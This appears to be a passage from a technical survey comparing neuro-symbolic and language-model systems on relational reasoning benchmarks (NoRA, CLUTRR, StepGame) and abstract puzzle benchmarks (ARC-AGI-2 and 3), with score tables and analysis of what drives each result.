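*Accuracy in percent, from Das and colleagues. Two people in NoRA can have several relations at once, which an Edge Transformer can't represent directly, so the researchers tried two workarounds.*

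Every system failed on the problems with three or more off-path links. The only good score for going back and forth, 78.5%, is misleading. The same network scored 5.6% on problems without ambiguous facts, which should be easier. Das and colleagues found that the systems solved most of the ambiguous problems through shortcuts.

The table has no scores for the three rule learners that did best on CLUTRR. Das and colleagues left out R5 and NCRL because these can only follow paths. They left out CTPs because NoRA has too many rules for CTPs to handle efficiently, and because CTPs can't represent constraints such as "nobody lives in two cities". NoRA is therefore evidence that the rule learners handle only a narrow range of problems, but it doesn't show that they do worse than neural networks on problems that both can attempt.

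To test whether the systems failed because the training data lacked necessary knowledge, Das and colleagues made a second version of NoRA in which they stitched every test problem together from training problems. The systems still could not handle off-path reasoning. Knowing the rules isn't enough either, at least for older language models. Das and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, the complete list of rules and asked it to apply them to unambiguous stories. It was almost perfect when all the links were on the path, but it solved none of the problems with three off-path links and seven steps. Newer models are probably better at this. In Mohsenvand's tests, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 63 of 64 questions about running textbook algorithms on inputs of 64 items.

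### A bias that fits the benchmark

The rule learners' success on CLUTRR is better evidence for symbolic structure than NS-VQA's success on CLEVR. NS-VQA's executor contained the benchmark's rules, whereas CTPs, R5 and Mohsenvand's layer had to learn theirs. But their designers supplied the form of the rules, in which two relations that share a person combine into one, and every rule in CLUTRR has that form. The graph neural networks had to learn this form from chains of two to four relations, and such short chains put little pressure on them to learn it.

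This kind of help is legitimate if the same form fits the problems people want to solve. It fits family trees with simple relations, and it would fit flight connections or chains of command. When it doesn't fit, the harm depends on how strictly the system enforces it. An Edge Transformer is only biased toward combining pairs through a third person, and it solved 80–90% of NoRA's problems when they resembled the training problems. R5, which enforces the form strictly, could not have used the link to Wes even with unlimited training data.

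The best choice of structure can also change with the subject. Das and colleagues made a third dataset, HetioNet, whose rules concern diseases, genes and drugs rather than families. Most systems again had trouble with off-path reasoning, but this time EpiGNN did better on it than the Edge Transformers.

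## Family relations read from stories: CLUTRR and language models

CLUTRR is solved for systems that are given the family graph. Starting from the story is harder because the system has to find the facts in the text before it can apply rules, and each reading mistake can make the answer wrong.

Suppose a system reads each fact correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would read all ten facts of a long story correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Even perfect rules would give the wrong answer for most of the other stories, because they would be applied to at least one wrong fact. To get all ten facts right in 95% of stories, the system would have to read each fact correctly about 99.5% of the time.

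This estimate is rough. Some mistakes don't change the answer. In the family from the previous section, a system that labels Sam as Mia's daughter will still find that Zoe is Mia's granddaughter. But a system can also invent relations that aren't in the story, and the formula doesn't count those.

Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, measured how much errors in extracting facts from the stories reduce a model's score. They trained a graph neural network on chains of two to four relations and tested it on chains of up to ten. It scored 60.7% with the true facts and 24.9% with facts extracted by a small language model. The extraction recovered about 71% of the true facts, and a single missing fact can remove the only chain of relations linking two people. The network has no explicit rules, but a program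 that applied rules exactly would also need the missing fact.

### Text networks in 2019

Sinha and colleagues asked crowd workers to write short narratives, each based on one, two or three facts. They collected 6,016 narratives and joined them to make longer stories. In one, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and then calls his brother Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son Jim. To see that Brett is Jim's grandfather, a reader has to connect each "his" with the right man and then combine three relations.

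The test stories use narratives that never appear in training. On short stories, the best text network, which combined the pretrained language model BERT with an LSTM, scored 67%. The graph attention network scored 100% when given the graphs. All the text networks did worse as the chains grew longer.

Sinha and colleagues then used the same narratives for training and testing, and the text networks became competitive with the graph network. Unfamiliar wording had therefore caused most of the gap. Familiar wording didn't solve the problem of longer chains, though, since the graph network also becomes less accurate on them.

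People also find the stories hard when they hurry. Crowd workers, who averaged 83 seconds per question, answered 77% of the three-relation questions and 41% of the six-relation ones correctly. Trained annotators with unlimited time took about six minutes per question and answered them all correctly.

### Learning to read and reason together: DSR-LM

*Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSR-LM, which learns to extract family relations from text and learns the rules for combining them at the same time. It uses RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that is very small by current standards, to process one to three sentences at a time and give each pair of people a probability for each of 20 relations. A logic engine then combines these probabilities. If Rich is Dorothy's brother with probability 0.9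 and Kim is Rich's daughter with probability 0.8, then Kim is Dorothy's niece with probability 0.72. Like NS-CL on CLEVR, DSR-LM needs only the final answers for training.

DSR-LM was trained on chains of two and three relations and scored 61.0% on chains of two to ten. A version that received the true graph scored 98.8% on chains of four to ten. Replacing the learned rules with 92 hand-written ones raised the score on stories by only 0.4 points, much less than the variation between runs, so the learned rules were not the cause of the lower score on stories.

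The reader identified single relations correctly 84.7% of the time. It typically made mistakes such as labeling a father and daughter at a father-daughter dance as husband and wife. If every fact had to be right, a system with this accuracy would solve 19% of ten-relation stories and about 40% on average across all lengths. DSR-LM did much better than this estimate, probably because it read overlapping passages and kept probabilities instead of choosing one reading. Its designers also supplied consistency rules, for example that if A is B's father, B is A's son or daughter. Without these rules, the score fell to 51.5%.

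### A language model as the reader: LLM-ASP

A large language model can extract facts without any training on the task. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) describes a system called LLM-ASP, in which GPT-3 turns sentences into facts, guided by a few examples in its prompt. A solver for answer set programming, a type of logic programming, then applies hand-written rules to those facts.

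Yang and colleagues tested LLM-ASP on CLUTRR stories with and without distracting facts, but not on its long chains. They assumed that the solver would handle any combination of rules, which is true only if GPT-3 reads the facts correctly. On the original version of the benchmark, LLM-ASP scored 68.5% on stories without distractions. They traced the low score to errors in the benchmark, such as narratives that didn't match the family graph. On a newer version, with the same model and rules, it scored 97%. Of all 400 stories from the newer version, LLM-ASP got 363 right, GPT-3 misread 21, and 16 still had faulty data.

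They also used StepGame, a similar benchmark about the positions of objects. In a story, A might be to the left of B, and B above and to the right of C. The solver turns each relation into a step on a grid and adds the steps, which is no harder for ten steps than for two. Here, "left" is (−1, 0) and "above and to the right" is (1, 1), which add up to (0, 1), so A is directly above C.

StepGame's sentences are also easier to read than CLUTRR's. Without using a language model, *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) matched each sentence to a list of known templates, passed the resulting facts to a solver, and made no errors. The method fails when a story uses a template that isn't on the list, whereas GPT-3 can handle many wordings of the same fact.

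LLM-ASP scored between 89% and 94% on StepGame stories of one to five steps, and its scores did not decline as the stories got longer. Yang and colleagues checked 1,000 of its answers by hand. LLM-ASP disagreed with the benchmark on 108 of them, and the benchmark was wrong in 107 of those cases. A network trained on StepGame beat LLM-ASP on stories of one to three steps, probably because it had learned to reproduce the wrong answers.

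### When the model can reason for itself: Path-of-Thoughts

Newer language models can do much of the reasoning themselves, which makes them a stronger baseline for the solver. *Extracting and Following Paths for Robust Relational Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a pipeline called Path-of-Thoughts, and the paper's current version includes GPT-5. A language model extracts all the people and relations from the story in one request. An ordinary search program then lists every path between the two people in the question, and the solver works out an answer for each path using the hand-written rules from LLM-ASP.

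| Model | CLUTRR, direct answer | CLUTRR, step-by-step prompt | CLUTRR, LLM-ASP | CLUTRR, Path-of-Thoughts | StepGame, ten steps, step-by-step prompt | StepGame, ten steps, Path-of-Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 57.6 | 56.7 | 67.7 | 40.0 | 86.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.9 | 57.4 | 67.3 | 67.6 | 44.5 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 28.6 | 55.2 | 2.3 | 65.4 | 60.5 | 87.8 |
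| GPT-5, medium effort | 73.2 | 70.2 | 44.0 | 72.3 | 82.0 | 87.8 |

*Accuracy in percent, from the Path-of-Thoughts study. The CLUTRR stories have chains of two to ten relations.*

With GPT-4o, the pipeline beat step-by-step prompting by 10 points. With GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, it scored 0.9 points lower than direct prompting. That gap is about nine of the 1,049 stories, and each result comes from a single trial, so the two methods are practically tied.

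With GPT-5 at minimal effort, a setting in which it reasons very little before answering, the pipeline beat direct answering by 37 points. The lead shrank to 10 points when the prompt asked for steps, and to 5 when the model answered several times and the most common answer was used. *ImplicitHop* (2026) found a similar weakness in three newer models with their reasoning switched off. All three were at least 94% accurate at connecting up to three facts from a prompt, but with six facts, one scored 29% and the other two did no better than chance. An exact executor uses little compute to replace reasoning that the model could do but isn't doing.

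The rules also account for only part of the gain. In a variant of Path-of-Thoughts, the language model reasons over the extracted paths in place of the solver. This variant scored 67.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, within 0.1 points of the solver, and 65.0% with GPT-5 at minimal effort. For these models, a clean list of relevant facts helped more than hand-written rules. With GPT-4o, the rules added another 6 points.

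LLM-ASP's scores show how much accuracy depends on the reading step. LLM-ASP uses the same rules as Path-of-Thoughts, but with GPT-5 it scored 28 points lower at medium effort and scored almost zero at minimal effort. The search for paths can't explain much of this gap, since removing it lowered Path-of-Thoughts' score by only half a point with GPT-4o. More likely, LLM-ASP's older prompts didn't get usable facts out of GPT-5.

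The scoring rule also favors the pipeline, because Path-of-Thoughts can return one answer for each path and is marked correct if any of them matches. When the researchers kept only the shortest path, accuracy with GPT-4o fell on stories with several paths. By their figures, this would lower accuracy on the whole test by about 3 points, and the pipeline would still be about 7 points ahead of step-by-step prompting.

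The solver's advantage is more lasting on StepGame. At ten steps, the pipeline beat GPT-5 at medium effort by 6 points, and it scored exactly 87.8% with three of the four model settings. If about 11% of StepGame's reference answers are wrong, as Yang and colleagues' check suggests, 87.8% is close to the highest score a correct system can get. At three steps, GPT-5 tied the pipeline at about 89%.

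Language models that reason without a solver can still fail on larger families. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) described families in plain template sentences and asked for every grandson. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false answers) of 0.78 with 10 people, 0.92 with 20, and zero with 40. The researchers mostly blame limits on response length, since an incomplete answer scored zero. A symbolic solver doesn't have this problem, and current models can write much longer responses.

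### Repairing the model's reasoning: Reason Popper-ly

Path-of-Thoughts does the reasoning outside the language model, whereas *Reason Popper-ly* (Chen and Ma, 2026) lets the model reason and uses a program to check its conclusions against a table of rules. The model writes out its steps, marking each as a fact from the story or a conclusion from two earlier steps. Suppose the model has worked out that Ivy is Mia's daughter and Zoe is Ivy's daughter, but then concludes that Zoe is Mia's niece. The table lists a daughter's daughter as a granddaughter, so the program corrects the step, deletes everything after it, and has the model continue from there. If the table has no rule for a pair of relations, the program leaves the step unchanged.

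Chen and Ma compared this with the model alone and with a full symbolic pipeline, in which the model only extracts the facts and the remaining steps use the same table.

| Model | Alone, 2–3 relations | Pipeline, 2–3 | Repair, 2–3 | Alone, 8–10 relations | Pipeline, 8–10 | Repair, 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.2 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 59.9 | 69.5 | 75.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 56.9 | 66.8 | 71.4 |
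| Qwen-3.5, 4B | 57.0 | 75.1 | 73.2 | 19.1 | 46.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-4, E4B | 65.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 14.4 | 42.2 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 39.5 | 63.9 | 70.4 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 42.5 |

*Accuracy in percent on CLUTRR, from Chen and Ma.*

For most models, the pipeline and repair performed similarly on short chains, but repair did better on the longest chains for all five. GPT-5.4 scored 5.6 points higher with repair than with the pipeline on those chains. That gap is about the size of the variation between test folds, but it is more believable because repair led for every model.

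The pipeline fails when the extracted graph is missing a link or contains a wrong one, and longer stories give it more chances to fail. With repair, the model still works from the story itself and can draw conclusions that don't fit into a list of extracted facts. But repair can only correct a conclusion that breaks a rule, so if the model misreads an uncle as a father and reasons correctly from there, every step passes the check.

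GPT-5.4 reversed the direction of a family relation in 75% of its detected errors. For example, if Ivy is Leo's daughter, a chain from Ivy to Leo needs the relation "father", but the model sometimes used "daughter". Only 16% of its errors came from combining two relations incorrectly, compared with 43–49% for the small models.

The rule table was only partly learned from examples. Popper, a program that finds logical rules consistent with right and wrong examples, derived rules from the models' own reasoning on short stories. Chen and Ma then checked these rules against the benchmark's own and added any that were missing. The table therefore contains the rules that generated the answers, as NS-VQA's executor did on CLEVR. Using such a table is reasonable when the rules are known, but GPT-5.4's 15-point gain combines the benefits of exact checking and of knowing the benchmark's rules.

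### Keeping the reader's doubts

Mohsenvand's attention layer, which learned CLUTRR's 62 rules exactly from graphs, is also the clearest example of how reading errors affect exact rules. For the text version, he connected it to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, without changing the model's weights. The model alone, reasoning step by step, got 33.3% of the test stories right.

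In the simplest version, the model named the relation between each pair of people mentioned near each other, and the layer treated every relation as true. This version scored 34.6%, hardly better than the model alone. The model identified 88.6% of the stated relations correctly, but it also named a relation for 31% of the pairs for which the story stated none. Yes-or-no logic gives these false facts the same weight as true ones, so the rules derive more false facts from them.

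Keeping the model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no facts raised the layer's score to 56.5% with no further training. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to Sam being Mia's son, 0.8 to Ivy being Sam's sister, and 0.5 to Ivy being Mia's sister, which is wrong. With yes-or-no facts, Ivy is both Mia's daughter and her sister, and the layer can't choose between them. With probabilities, "daughter" gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and "sister" gets 0.5, so the layer picks the right answer. (The layer adds the negative logarithms of the probabilities and picks the smallest total, which is equivalent.) It can still pick the wrong answer if the model assigns a high probability to a misreading.

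Mohsenvand then trained a small component between the language model and the layer, using only the stories' answers, and the score rose to 64.6%. But the component named only 76.5–79.1% of the stated relations correctly, compared with 88.6% for the language model alone. It had started using some relation names with meanings of its own, which the rule table happened to turn into right answers. This is a reasoning shortcut, and it made the symbols less trustworthy even though the score was higher.

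Exact rules can handle very long inputs when the reading is nearly perfect. Mohsenvand also tested template sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and asked whether one person was another's ancestor. Qwen misread only 2 of 24,192 test sentences. The layer trained on at most 16 statements and, by combining several readings of each wording, answered every test question correctly with up to 1,000 statements. The language model alone performed at chance with 64 or more statements. The test included two wordings absent from training, though they reused familiar words. This is strong length generalization, but the sentences were far simpler than CLUTRR's.

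### Why the scores can't be ranked

Reason Popper-ly's 75.1% and GPT-5's 73.2% are not directly comparable, because the tests, the scoring and the help each system received all differed.

| System | Score | Test stories | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSR-LM | 61.0 | Chains of 2–10, after training on 2–3 | Learned |
| LLM-ASP with GPT-3 | 90.8 | 400 from a corrected version, some with distracting facts | Written by people |
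| Path-of-Thoughts with GPT-4o | 67.7 | Chains of 2–10, any matching answer counts | Written by people |
| GPT-5, medium effort, direct answer | 73.2 | Same stories as Path-of-Thoughts | None supplied |
| Attention layer with Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | Same stories, after training on 2–4 | Learned |
| Reason Popper-ly with GPT-5.4 | 75.1 | Chains of 8–10 from the researchers' own sample, exact match | Learned, then completed from the benchmark |

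*Accuracy in percent on CLUTRR from text.*

Comparisons between a pipeline and its model alone within a single study are more informative, but they don't fully agree either. GPT-5.4 alone averages about 72% in Chen and Ma's study, with each chain length weighted equally, which is close to GPT-5's 73.2% in the Path-of-Thoughts study. Yet Chen and Ma's pipeline gained about 5 points over the model alone, while Path-of-Thoughts gained nothing over GPT-5. Both pipelines extract facts with a language model and apply exact rules. One plausible reason for the difference is that Chen and Ma took their rules partly from the benchmark.

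Having the benchmark's rules helps because they simplify real families. Under CLUTRR's rules, a husband's daughter is one's own daughter, but in reality she may be a stepdaughter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 often answered "stepdaughter" or "stepmother" where CLUTRR's answer was "daughter" or "mother". A language model's knowledge of real families can therefore lose it points for a sensible answer, while a solver that uses CLUTRR's table of rules always follows them.

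Faulty stories make the scores even harder to interpret. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues also found wrong and incomplete answers in their test data. Longer stories combine more crowd-written narratives, so they are more likely to include one that doesn't match the family graph. Some of the decline in scores on longer stories may therefore come from errors in the stories, which would affect any model. Faults in the data may be why almost every way of using GPT-5 at medium effort, with or without a solver, scored between 67% and 73%.

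GPT-5.4 is the newest model in these comparisons, and stronger ones have come out since. A fair test of a current model would use only unambiguous questions with checked stories and include the solver's rule table in the model's prompt. When given the rules, o3 was already almost perfect on similar single-path problems from Das and colleagues.

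## Writing programs to solve new puzzles: ARC

Every CLUTRR story follows the same small set of rules, so a system can learn them once, or a person can write them down. Program synthesis is for problems that each have their own rule. The system gets a few inputs with their correct outputs, searches for a program that turns every input into its output, and runs that program on a new input. ViperGPT also wrote a program for each photograph, but it started from a question that specified what to compute. Here the system has to infer what to compute from the examples.

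If the program contains the right rule, it works on inputs that are larger or more complicated than the examples. But the search can be enormous, and several programs may fit the examples when only one has the right rule.

### One puzzle by hand

The standard test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each task has a few pairs of colored input and output grids, followed by a new input. The system has to produce the output grid for the new input with every cell correct. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from 2025, allows two attempts.

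Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, give a simplified example with two demonstrations. In both, the background cells enclosed by a blue object turn yellow, and unrelated cells, such as a stray red one, stay the same. The test input has a blue object of a different size and shape. One program that solves it has four steps:

1. Take the most common color as the background.
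2. Group touching cells of other colors into objects.
3. For each blue object, find the background cells it completely encloses.
4. Color those cells yellow.

If the object in each demonstration had a one-cell hole at its center, the program "color the center cell of each blue object yellow" would fit the demonstrations equally well but fail on a test object with a larger hole. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) points out that a program can reproduce all the demonstrations and still be wrong on the test input.

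ARC's designers give each task its own rule and keep the contest's test tasks secret, so a system can't have learned the rule in training. Only general ideas carry over from one task to the next, such as those of an object, a hole or a symmetry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual contest, describes a human study which found that people with no prior training can solve every ARC-AGI-2 task.

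### Searching for the program

Suppose a puzzle language has 20 operations and the solution takes six steps. There are 20^6, or 64 million, sequences to try, before counting the colors and positions each step may need.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis, Maxwell Nye and colleagues published in 2021, shortened this search by learning a library. It solved the tasks it could, looked for fragments that recurred in its solutions, and saved them as new operations. It also trained a network to predict which operations a new task would need. In the example above, if the six steps consist of two three-step fragments already in the library, the system has 22 operations and needs two steps, so there are only 484 possible sequences.

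A strong early approach to the original ARC was to write operations by hand and search through combinations of them, as Johan Wind's winning entry did in the 2020 contest. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, which uses no neural network. It runs an evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern matchers, for the program that best compresses a task's examples. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for $0.000035 each. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private tasks at $0.20 each, more than 5,000 times the price.

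Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. They argue that this shows the value of mixing the two approaches, though they don't recommend returning to purely symbolic AI. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a higher score of 35.69% on the public leaderboard from a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch.

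### Write a program or draw the answer?

A language model can skip most of this search because it was trained on a great deal of code. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations. The ARC literature calls this approach induction. In the alternative, called transduction, a network produces the output grid directly from the demonstrations.

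In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches under unusually fair conditions. They trained one network to write programs and another, with the same architecture and training puzzles, to write output grids. They generated the puzzles by varying Python programs that solve ARC's training tasks. Only the program-writing network used an executor, the Python interpreter.

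| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Write a program | 38 |
| Predict the grid | 43 |
| Both together | 56.75 |
| Average person | 60.2 |

*Percent of ARC's public evaluation tasks, from Li, Hu and colleagues.*

The copy that wrote programs solved 38% of tasks and the copy that predicted outputs directly solved 43%, so the executor gave no overall advantage. But the copies often solved different tasks, and the combined system solved 56.75%. If it solved only tasks that at least one copy could solve, then at most about 24% of tasks were solved by both (38 + 43 − 56.75). At least 14% were therefore solved only by writing programs, and at least 19% only by direct prediction. Programs did better on exact computation and on puzzles that combine several ideas, while direct prediction did better on vaguer visual concepts, which are hard to put into code.

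Programs also have the practical advantage that a system can test them. The combined system ran each candidate program on the demonstrations and used the answer from one that reproduced them all. If none did, it used the direct prediction. It could not test a predicted grid this way because it did not have the correct output. The test is imperfect, since about 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations were false positives.

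The contest results from that year are consistent with this. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best entries using only one of the two routes scored around 40%, and that every top entry used both.

### Adding objects and patterns to Grok-4

Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (not the group behind NoRA) built a system that gives a language model more structure than a programming language does. Ordinary code first finds each grid's background and objects, and records each object's position, size, colors and holes. Another language model, o4-mini, then looks at each demonstration five times, each time picking from 22 transformations, called Unit Patterns, such as "cavity fill".

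Next, the system filters the guesses. If a guess is a complete program, the system runs it and compares the result with the demonstration's output. Many guesses are incomplete, and for these the system checks only that they refer to objects and colors that actually appear, are compatible with the grid's changes, and recur across demonstrations. The three most frequent patterns become a hint, such as "fill every enclosed cavity of the blue object with yellow". Grok-4 then reads the demonstrations and the hint and usually writes the output grid directly. It does this several times, and the system takes a majority vote on each cell.

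| Version | ARC-AGI-2 public tasks |
|---|---|
| Grok-4, one answer | 15.0 |
| Grok-4, several answers and a vote | 17.5 |
| Grok-4 with hints, one answer | 20.5 |
| Grok-4 with hints, several answers and a vote | 24.4 |
| ARC Lang Solver | 26.6 |
| Full system combined with ARC Lang Solver | 30.8 |

*Percent of tasks solved, from Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues. Grok-4's published score is 16.0%.*

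The hints added 5.5 points with one answer and 6.9 with voting. This gain may not all come from the symbolic structure, because two other language models helped prepare the hints. o4-mini detected patterns, and Claude Opus 4 described ambiguous shapes. A fairer control would have the same two models give Grok-4 their observations in ordinary prose. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations also change the prompts and the amount of preprocessing.

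The comparison with Jeremy Berman's ARC Lang Solver weakens the case for the patterns. That system has no object lists or fixed patterns. A language model writes instructions in English, tries them on the demonstrations, and revises the ones that come closest. ARC Lang Solver scored 2 points more than the system with the 22 patterns. The ensemble's further gain suggests that the two systems solve partly different tasks, much as programs and direct predictions did.

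Das and colleagues designed the 22 patterns by hand from 100 training tasks, and report that many failures came from puzzles the patterns couldn't express. They had to write new patterns for KiVA, a set of visual analogies. With these, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 30.7% to 51.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, rose only from 76.0% to 79.0%.

### Learning the symbols and the rules together

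Each cell in an ARC puzzle is given as a number from 0 to 9, so a solver doesn't have to learn to read symbols from images. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Neural-Symbolic Joint Training* (2023), tried to learn rules from pictures, which requires learning to read the symbols too. Their system, NTOC, has a network that turns an image into probabilities for a set of yes-or-no variables, and a logic circuit that represents rules connecting those variables to the answer.

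At first the circuit allows every combination of variables and answers. NTOC repeatedly splits a case in two and deletes combinations that the training data make unlikely. A rule that allows everything never contradicts the data but predicts nothing, so NTOC looks for changes that rule out many combinations while making the data only slightly less probable. It then trains the network to agree with the new rules and searches again with the improved network.

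In the first task, systems added two numbers given as images of handwritten digits. They trained on three-digit numbers and were tested on up to 20 digits. In the second, they had to choose the best next move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pillars. They trained on five disks and were tested on seven or nine. A policy that compares only the top disks on the pillars works for any number of disks.

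| System | 5 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | Hanoi, more disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, given the correct rules | 89.7 | 80.9 | Timed out | 89.0 |
| NTOC, learns the rules | 91.2 | 82.9 | 68.6 | 86.1 |
| DNC, a network with external memory | 87.6 | 74.8 | 57.1 | 66.7 |
| LSTM | 81.6 | 61.1 | 35.1 | 79.3 |

*Percent of sequences with no mistakes, from Liu, Xu and colleagues.*

NTOC's lead over the networks on addition grows with length, from 4 points over the DNC at five digits to 12 at twenty. The lead over the DNC grows mostly because a gap of about one point per column compounds, not because NTOC generalizes better to longer sums. If every column is equally likely to go wrong, NTOC's score of 91.2% at five digits means 98.2% per column, because 0.982^5 is about 0.912. The same calculation gives NTOC 98.1% per column at both ten and twenty digits. The DNC gets 97.4%, 97.1%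 and 97.2% at the three lengths, so it barely deteriorates either. Only the LSTM gets noticeably worse per column, falling from 96.0% to 94.9%.

The researchers fed all the systems one column at a time, starting from the right, so a longer sum only meant repeating the same step more times. This arrangement is itself a form of structure, and the networks had it too. The remaining difficulty was mainly in reading the digits. NTOC's score on 20 digits rose from 68.6% to 91.9% when the long test sums reused digit images from training, and Liu, Xu and colleagues found that most of its errors came from misread digits.

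The Hanoi result is better evidence for learned rules, because NTOC beat the LSTM by 7 points and the DNC by 19 on larger puzzles. But NTOC had some help, including 500 examples that taught it to compare two disks, and it is far easier to learn rules for Hanoi's few possible moves than for an ARC grid.

### Programs as models of a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. An agent sees a 64 × 64 grid and a list of legal actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number a person needs on a first attempt, and 100% means matching people on every level of every game.

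Program synthesis still applies, but the examples now come from the agent's own moves. Suppose pressing "right" has moved a blue square one cell each time. The agent writes a program that predicts the next grid by moving the square one cell right. When the square stops at a gray cell, the prediction is wrong, so the agent adds a rule that gray cells block movement and checks the new program against every earlier move. It can then test plans in the program without using up actions in the game.

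*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a system that works this way. The system also rewrites its program to make it simpler, on the theory that a simpler program is more likely to contain the true rule. Schema, a system by Zeng and colleagues, adds a separate step for deciding what the objects in the grid are. It scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When a game scored below 80, the team reran it on the stronger model and kept the better result.

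*Schema* (2026), the paper on the same system, makes the more useful comparison, against the same language models in their ordinary coding tools, which could already keep notes and run code. Schema beat these baselines by 34.4 to 40.7 points. With Fable 5, it cleared all 25 public games, while the ordinary tool cleared 14. Being able to write programs was therefore not enough, and a procedure for building and testing them helped a lot.

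It is hard to tell which part of the procedure helped. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) argues that systems like these differ in model, memory, prompting and planning all at once, so their total scores can't show what the executable program contributes. Memory alone can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long histories, neither of which adds any rules. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools hurt its agent, which writes its own code.

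### Which systems lead in late 2026

General language models now have the highest scores on both benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 score uses the "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning between moves, as OpenAI recommended. Faisal reports that under ARC Prize's standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

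| System | What surrounds the model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | Provider adapter on ARC-AGI-3 | 95.8 | 100 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter on ARC-AGI-3 | 95.0 | 99.9 | $19,000 for ARC-AGI-3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard setup | – | 62.7 | $26,000 |
| Frieder's contest system | Agents write and test programs | 87.2 | 75.6 | Four L4 GPUs for 12 hours; one RTX PRO 6000 for 9 hours |
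| Tycho | Tested program for each game | – | 100, public games | $2,986 |

*Scores in percent.*

Tycho lets a language model delegate building a game's program to a separate builder. It matched the best general models for less than a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's cost, but that result is on the public games, which seem to be easier. GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. The GPT-6 costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Tycho's come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

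The contest is a better place to judge hybrids on compute use, because entries run offline on fixed hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects their solutions and corrects the output grids. Twelve hours on four modest GPUs is about 12 GPU-minutes per task, if the contest has 240 tasks, as Case and Danger report. The overall winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner.

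A hybrid built on a cheap open model therefore comes within about 9 points of the best general model on ARC-AGI-2, though the two were tested on different hidden tasks. This score isn't due to the programs alone. Frieder also compressed the model, distilled it and trained it with reinforcement learning, and concludes that no single component explains the result.

Systems with added structure can also lose their lead quickly. Schema scored 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, when the best general model scored 30% on the hidden games. By early September, GPT-6 had scored 99.95% with the provider adapter. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues set a record of 30.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025, but a year later that was a third of the top score.

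### Proposing answers and checking them

The symbolic part of these systems can propose answers or check them. AlexNot's search proposes answers, as do the 22 patterns, which limit what the system can suggest. The Python interpreter in Li, Hu and colleagues' system checks proposals that a network makes.

Incomplete hand-built structure does the most damage when proposing programs, because a rule outside the pattern list is never suggested. A checker is less restrictive and can make an unreliable proposer useful. Suppose a network writes the right program once in a thousand attempts. In 2,000 attempts, it has about an 86% chance of writing at least one right program (1 − 0.999^2000), and a perfect checker would find it. A majority vote would miss it because nearly all the other attempts are wrong.

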